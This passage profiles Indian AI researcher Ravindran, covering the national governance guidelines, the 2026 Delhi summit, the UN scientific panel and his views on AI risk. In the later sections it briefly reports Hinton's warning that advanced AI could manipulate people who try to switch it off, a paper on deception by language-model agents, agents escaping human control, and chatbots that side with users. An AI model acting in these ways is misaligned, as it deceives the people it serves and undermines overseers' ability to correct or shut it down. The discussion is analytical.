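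The government has also acted on some of the institutional proposals. In April, Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that a newly formed AI Governance and Economic Group was preparing to advocate a unified legal framework for AI companies, including developers of large language models. The group appears to be the proposed AI Governance Group under a longer name. If the government adopts the framework, it will have departed from the committee's advice within about a year. On 31 October MeitY launched a handbook on using DEPA for AI training (Hindustan Times, *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy*, 2026).

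Other work is late. A separate government committee on AI and copyright, whose advice Ravindran's committee was awaiting, had promised its second paper by February 2026. It had not prepared it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The government's February summary, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), lists the incident database as a medium-term task. Ravindran's committee had said MeitY might publish a schedule for complying with the accountability measures within nine to twelve months. That period ended in early November 2026, apparently without a schedule.

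In October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. It had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

### The Delhi summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the fourth in a series that began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where governments warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Ravindran chaired the summit's working group on Safe and Trusted AI, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. Only countries and international organisations belonged to the group, not companies, but Ravindran said that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA all supported one of its main proposals.

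That proposal was the Trusted AI Commons, a shared repository of safety benchmarks, test protocols and good practice for the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, where developers often lack suitable tests. A health ministry planning a chatbot in a language with little training data could look there for a way to check the chatbot's answers. Ravindran says the Commons did not receive enough money for development work, so at first it will only collect and publicise what others have made. In June 2026 he expected it to be announced soon, with India as host, and said that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, had agreed to feature the Commons' contents in its own repositories.

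The working group's other product was a guidance note on AI governance that 22 countries endorsed. It lists issues that a national AI policy should address, including computing power, training and regulation, and each country decides how to handle them. Ravindran said the first draft borrowed principles from the Indian guidelines. He also said almost none of the endorsing countries would have supported a prescriptive text, so their number is a poor measure of how far they agree on actual rules.

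Ravindran was involved in a third initiative, the Global South Research Network for Trustworthy AI, which brings together research institutes and civil society groups. It was not an official product of the summit, and no government backs it, though the IndiaAI Mission approved of it. CeRAI lists work on such a network among its projects, so the centre is directly involved. The Commons and the guidance note, by contrast, came from the governments' working group, which Ravindran led in a personal capacity.

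### Did the summit sideline safety?

Before the summit, Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, noted that "Safe and Trusted AI" was only one of seven themes, and argued that the other six depended on it. She also noted that the AI Safety Institute had not yet appeared on the agenda. Afterwards, some Western press coverage portrayed the summit as retreating from the Bletchley summit's focus on frontier risks and moving towards access and development.

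Ravindran rejected this in the interview with Singh. He estimated that "more than 60 percent" of the events and discussions dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters that contribute to safe AI. This figure cannot settle the argument, because it is a spoken estimate and includes access, which critics thought had displaced safety. A session on cheaper computing power for universities could count towards the 60 percent without any discussion of dangerous models. Carnegie India's written notes on the episode give the category as "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration", which makes the claim sound stronger than the one he made.

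The Commons and the guidance note are his better evidence that the summit did not ignore safety. He also pointed to voluntary commitments by frontier AI companies to consider the Global South and to publish data on how people use their models. He counts job losses as a safety issue and argued that governments need such data to plan for them. But he kept the commitments "lightweight", in his word, and two companies declined to sign.

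Much of the disagreement is thus about what counts as safety. Ravindran uses the term broadly, to include trust and jobs, and the summit gave safety in that sense a good deal of attention. The critics are right that catastrophic risks from frontier models no longer led the agenda. Ravindran does not really dispute this, since he told Singh that an exclusive focus on safety might have been counterproductive in the Global South.

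### The international scientific bodies

Ravindran has also had some part in the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI led by Yoshua Bengio, CeRAI's honorary advisor. Singh listed "the UK State of the Science report", an early name for the project, among Ravindran's safety and governance work, but neither of them explained what he did for it. He recommended the report to her listeners, particularly the previous edition, and said he disagreed with many things in the current one.

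Ravindran sits on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members on 12 February 2026, days before the Delhi summit, although Carnegie India's page dates his appointment after the summit. The members, who include Bengio, were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. Their term runs until 11 February 2029, according to IISD, a sustainable development think tank. The panel's task is to publish an annual assessment of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Governments can use its findings to make policy, but the panel does not make rules for them.

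Ravindran said he was honoured to be "representing India" and the voice of the Global South, according to ThePrint's *IIT-M professor appointed to UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Formally he represents neither, because panel members serve in a personal capacity. This matters because the panel may have to assess the kind of light regulation he helped design for the Indian government.

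## What Ravindran has said about the risks of AI

Ravindran expects more harm from people who use AI badly or too soon than from AI that escapes human control. He has held roughly this view since before CeRAI existed, but his reasons have changed as the technology has improved.

### Statements up to 2024

In 2019 Ravindran compared AI to a toddler taking its first steps. According to IIT Madras' *Digital Footprint*, a list of his talks and articles, he argued that labels such as "the end of the human race" did not really apply to AI yet, and that its users make it good or evil.

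In March 2023, shortly before the centre opened, Ravindran gave an interview to the news site Scroll. *How could AI be regulated without hobbling innovation?* (Nair, 2023) covered ethical uses of AI, the need for rules, and facial recognition. Facial recognition can do harm without being very intelligent, since a false match can lead police to the wrong person.

In December of that year, Ravindran's *The next (r)evolution. Managing human-allied Artificial Intelligence* (2023) disputed that AI would soon become smarter than humans, a point known as the "singularity". He wrote that current systems "blindly follow patterns in the data" and do not truly understand the world. He was more concerned with practical problems. For example, if a designer says that a tool for reading medical scans is right 93 times out of 100, a doctor may not know whether the other seven cases are missed illnesses or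 false alarms. He wanted regulations to mandate performance guarantees in each field, and insurance for failures that researchers could not foresee. The national guidelines that his committee wrote two years later relied mostly on voluntary measures instead.

Ravindran gave a talk at a conference on responsible computing in October 2024, and his colleague Kumar summarised it in *Responsible Computing*, a post on the centre's blog. Ravindran compared an AI model to the engine of a car, and said that a safe car also needs brakes and airbags. For AI, the equivalents include filters on a model's output, checks after its release, and suitable laws. He also thought that ChatGPT's ease of use had given an advanced tool to many people who did not understand its risks.

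Two months later he and Krishnan Narayanan published an article in The Times of India titled "AI safety isn't just about preventing a 'rogue AI'". Summarizing its argument on his Bluesky account, ravib-iitm, he wrote that AI safety has to go beyond existential threats and include alignment, the safety of whole systems, and long-term effects on society. Alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, is a central concern of people who worry about extinction. At this stage he wanted to widen the field and did not dismiss its original subject.

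### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Ravindran had earlier described AI as a toddler, but by December 2025 he was saying that it was already better than humans at many tasks, though its progress was "very uneven" (interview with Warrier, 2025, *TCS Hiring 2 Bus Loads Of Kids Every Year Won't Happen*, on the Indian news site Rediff). No human can beat the best chess programs or absorb as much knowledge as a language model. He was now confident because people could still decide how much power to give these systems.

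Ravindran spoke more about the speed of AI progress in a June 2026 conversation with Singh for Carnegie India. He called the pace mind-boggling and said that some new abilities had come as a surprise. But he also named "existential risk" and "explainability" as the two most overused terms in AI safety, although making AI understandable was one of CeRAI's three founding themes. He said that AI must be safe and be seen to be safe, and that trust is therefore the broader idea. CeRAI lists a 2026 Hindustan Times article by him with a title on the same theme, "Safety in AI doesn't necessarily mean it's trustworthy".

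He was more combative in a two-part Rediff interview that September, accusing the West of fear-mongering. His language about extinction warnings thus became harsher while AI became much stronger.

### His argument about extinction

In the June conversation, Ravindran mentioned a "0.0001 percent" existential risk, or one in a million, as an example of how not to open a discussion of AI in countries that need better health care and schools. The figure was not an estimate, and he offered no calculation. He argued that existential risk is a fine topic for people who do not rely on AI for basic services. That is a reason for poorer countries to care more about AI's benefits, but it does not affect how likely a catastrophe is, and human extinction would include the people in those countries.

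Ravindran told Warrier (2026), in *When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity*, that "a long set of decisions" has to come between a computer's output and any effect in the real world, and that there is no "clean path from AI development to human extermination". For example, for a model to shut down a power grid, someone would have to connect it to the controls and give it permission to send commands, and an engineer would have to fail to notice or reverse what it did.

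The length of the chain is reassuring only if the failures in it are independent. Suppose a disaster requires five safeguards to fail, each with a one in ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the risk is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if a single cause can defeat all five, the risk could be as high as one in ten.

Software agents, which plan and act towards a goal by themselves, could be such a cause. Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the UN's scientific panel with Ravindran, co-wrote *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which argues that unchecked agents could lead to an irreversible loss of human control. An agent takes many of the intermediate steps itself, so fewer people get a chance to stop it.

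By June 2026, when Singh and Ravindran spoke, AI models could already find unknown flaws in software by themselves and carry out multi-step cyberattacks. These models can make many of the decisions on their own that a human attacker would have to make at each step.

Being able to hack is far from being able to cause extinction. Ravindran's point is stronger for physical steps, such as making a pathogen, where people control the laboratories and equipment. It is a good reason to think that extinction would be difficult to cause, but not enough to treat the risk as negligible.

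### Will people keep control?

Ravindran also argues that people choose whether to hand over control. In 2025, Warrier asked him about a statement by Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist of the AI company Anthropic, that humans must decide by 2030 whether to risk losing control of AI. Ravindran replied that nobody would let automated software, whether AI or not, decide whether to press the nuclear button. He accepted that giving any automated system full power risks catastrophe, and that the risk is higher with AI. He concluded that people should never give up their agency where the stakes are high.

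This is good advice, but Kaplan worried about whether people will follow it. They may never face a single decision as clear as the nuclear button. A company is more likely to let AI write code, then let it review the code, and then let it release the code, because each step saves money and rivals have already taken it. Ravindran has described a similar pressure in cybersecurity, where he expects AI to check every new piece of code because attackers will use AI to look for flaws.

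Competition among AI developers weakens the choice further. According to Warrier's introduction to the first September interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown of AI development in September 2026, and his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Company heads would have less reason to call for an industry-wide slowdown if each company could comfortably slow down alone. All three men also kept competing before the call, whatever they thought of the risks, which is another reason not to rely on individual restraint.

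Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, has raised a different problem, which is that AI may soon be more intelligent than humans. He told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that year that such systems would be able to manipulate people, including those who might want to switch them off. A person could then keep the formal power to decide while the system steered the decision. Ravindran has reason to take this seriously, since he co-wrote a paper on deception by language-model agents and worries about people who trust chatbots too much.

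### Deployment before AI is ready

Ravindran told Warrier in *AI Can Disrupt Jobs, Not Doom Humanity* (2026) that his biggest fear was that humans would "rush to deploy" AI before it was ready. This fear is reasonable, since a hospital could install a diagnostic model that performs poorly on that hospital's patients, or a welfare office could let software cut off benefits without a person checking the decision.

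This fear also gives him less reason to be confident in human control. If people rush to use AI before it is ready, nobody can count on them to hold back when the stakes are high. He could answer that people who are careless with customer service would still be careful with nuclear weapons, but many dangerous uses lie between the two, including power grids, hospital systems and the software that runs banks.

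Amodei wants to slow the development of AI, whereas Ravindran is mostly concerned with its deployment. Controlling deployment is enough if a model can do harm only where somebody has chosen to use it, but it comes too late if a model can act dangerously during testing or if somebody steals it. In the first September interview, Ravindran said that to prevent harm, governments can set legal limits and clear rules on liability, while companies have to build the technology that enforces the limits. Most of this could also apply to development if governments wrote the rules early enough.

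### Superintelligence and the charge of fear-mongering

Ravindran also doubts that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, is worth the money. In 2025 he told Warrier that existing AI had about 95% of the capability needed to help every student in India, and that the missing parts were engineering and "last-mile connectivity", or getting the service to each user. He preferred a range of models with different strengths to one model that is good at everything. CeRAI's work on frugal AI follows a similar approach. By September 2026 he was asking what the economic value of superintelligence would be, and he warned that pushing for it without an answer would cause "all kinds of challenges".

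Ravindran may underrate what general models can do. In June he wanted India to use foreign frontier models to find flaws in its own software, because it was unclear whether Indian models could. He said India's developers had concentrated on other uses. Nobody can list all the valuable uses of a general model in advance, which is part of the case for building one. His doubts about superintelligence are also a reason to slow down, so he is closer to Amodei on this point than his tone suggests.

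In the second September interview, he said that talk of only scary outcomes was a narrative set by the West to "control a moat", a business term for an advantage that keeps competitors out. He believes Western countries want to stay ahead by scaring others away from using AI.

The suspicion is reasonable when applied to companies. A leading developer could gain from costly safety rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, or from a slowdown that preserves its lead. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that Amodei, Altman and Musk may have self-serving reasons for their warnings, but argue that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. They are right to separate motive from truth, because a person with a selfish motive can still be correct. The suspicion also fits Hinton poorly, since he gave up a job at Google and says he is sad to have spent his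 life developing AI. Nor does it explain why American companies work so hard to sell AI to Indians, or why Google helps to fund CeRAI.

Ravindran told Warrier that the UN panel's goal was to report the evidence about AI, without fear-mongering and without making "any hypothesis". Ruling out hypotheses would be a poor way to assess the risk of human extinction, which has no past cases to study. Engineers assess a nuclear reactor before any meltdown by working out how one might happen, testing the parts, and estimating how likely each failure is.

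### Emotional dependence and jobs

In June 2026 Singh asked which safety risk still received too little attention, and Ravindran named the human response to AI. He had already told Warrier that the emotional connection was "very scary", because people read empathy into an algorithm that produces words. He also mentioned AI-related psychosis to Singh and described a study of online arguments, in which people who had been rude to someone and then talked it over with an AI model were less likely to apologise because the model took their side. He wondered what would happen when children grew up with such advice, and compared it to how social media changed society before anyone had studied its effects.

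CeRAI lists a policy project on AI and mental health. Ravindran does not want such work to wait until others have dealt with existential risk, since there are enough researchers to study both. This position is more balanced than his remarks about fear-mongering.

Ravindran is optimistic about jobs overall but expects a hard transition. In 2025 he predicted that Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), a large Indian software company, would stop hiring "two bus loads of kids" from a college every year, and that software companies would not have jobs for the 400,000 to 500,000 people who graduate in computer science. He expected fewer people to work as programmers, designing programs and leading projects, and thought cheap AI tools would help people start small software companies.

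Ravindran was most worried about workers in their forties, who would have to retrain and were not senior enough to be indispensable. He was not worried about the young, because he expected them to lead the new economy. This does not fit his own forecast that new graduates will be the ones who miss out on software jobs. Some may start companies, but he gave no figures to show that enough of them would. He pointed to TikTok, which he said gave perhaps two million people a living that nobody had foreseen.

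He also treats careless automation as a safety problem. He told Singh that giving a whole role to AI is dangerous because AI is not ready to act independently, and he was unsure that it would be in his lifetime. An insurance company that replaced its claims staff with AI might save on wages and then wrongly reject thousands of claims before anyone noticed.

### Software flaws, open models and access

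Ravindran compared AI's new ability to find and exploit software flaws to a black swan, an event that almost nobody expects. He said it was alarming if people were complacent, and was especially concerned that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, seemed to have similar abilities. But defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. After a period of disruption, he expected a "new equilibrium" in which automatic security checks become a normal part of software testing.

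He acknowledged that this depends on how fast defenders act. After a flaw is found, a hospital with old equipment may take months to install the fix, and an attacker needs only one machine that is still vulnerable.

In a round of quick questions that allowed no explanation, Ravindran called open models a net positive for safety. Open models let a country such as India examine and adapt AI it did not build, and rely less on foreign companies. They also make his main fear harder to address, because a developer cannot stop a careless or malicious person from deploying a published model, and users can remove its safeguards. His answer is easier to defend for weaker models than for one that can find and exploit software flaws by itself.

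He said the next dollar would be best spent on "governance", ahead of alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). This fits his view that human decisions are the main source of danger. But regulators also need technical tools, since a ban on deceptive models is of little use if inspectors can't tell whether a model is deceptive.

Ravindran was less sure what to do about access to the strongest models, which he said two countries control (presumably the United States and China). He thought India should try to join them and, until then, use access to its large market as leverage. He expected countries to negotiate access with each other, as they did for earlier technologies with military uses, because governments probably decide much of who gets it. He admitted that he had no good answer and felt "a little lost" in international politics.

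### How his forecast has held up

In December 2025 Ravindran told Warrier that the hype about frontier models would slow down because the models would not "be able to deliver to the extent of the hype". He did not expect a collapse in AI investment, since AI was already useful for search and coding.

Progress in cybersecurity counts against this forecast. Six months later, Singh told him that models had shown abilities that would have seemed speculative a year earlier. Ravindran agreed that people had not expected them. When she spoke of how much had changed in a few months, he corrected her, saying it had been weeks.

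Ravindran did not specify which hype he meant. He was still right in December 2026 if he meant the promise of AI that outperforms people at everything, but he was wrong within a year if he meant that frontier models would make disappointing progress. His more careful statement in the same interview, that AI improves unevenly, has proved much more accurate. His later doubt that AI would be ready to act independently in his lifetime is harder to reconcile with models that find and exploit software flaws by themselves, though a model may be able to act alone and still make too many mistakes to be trusted.
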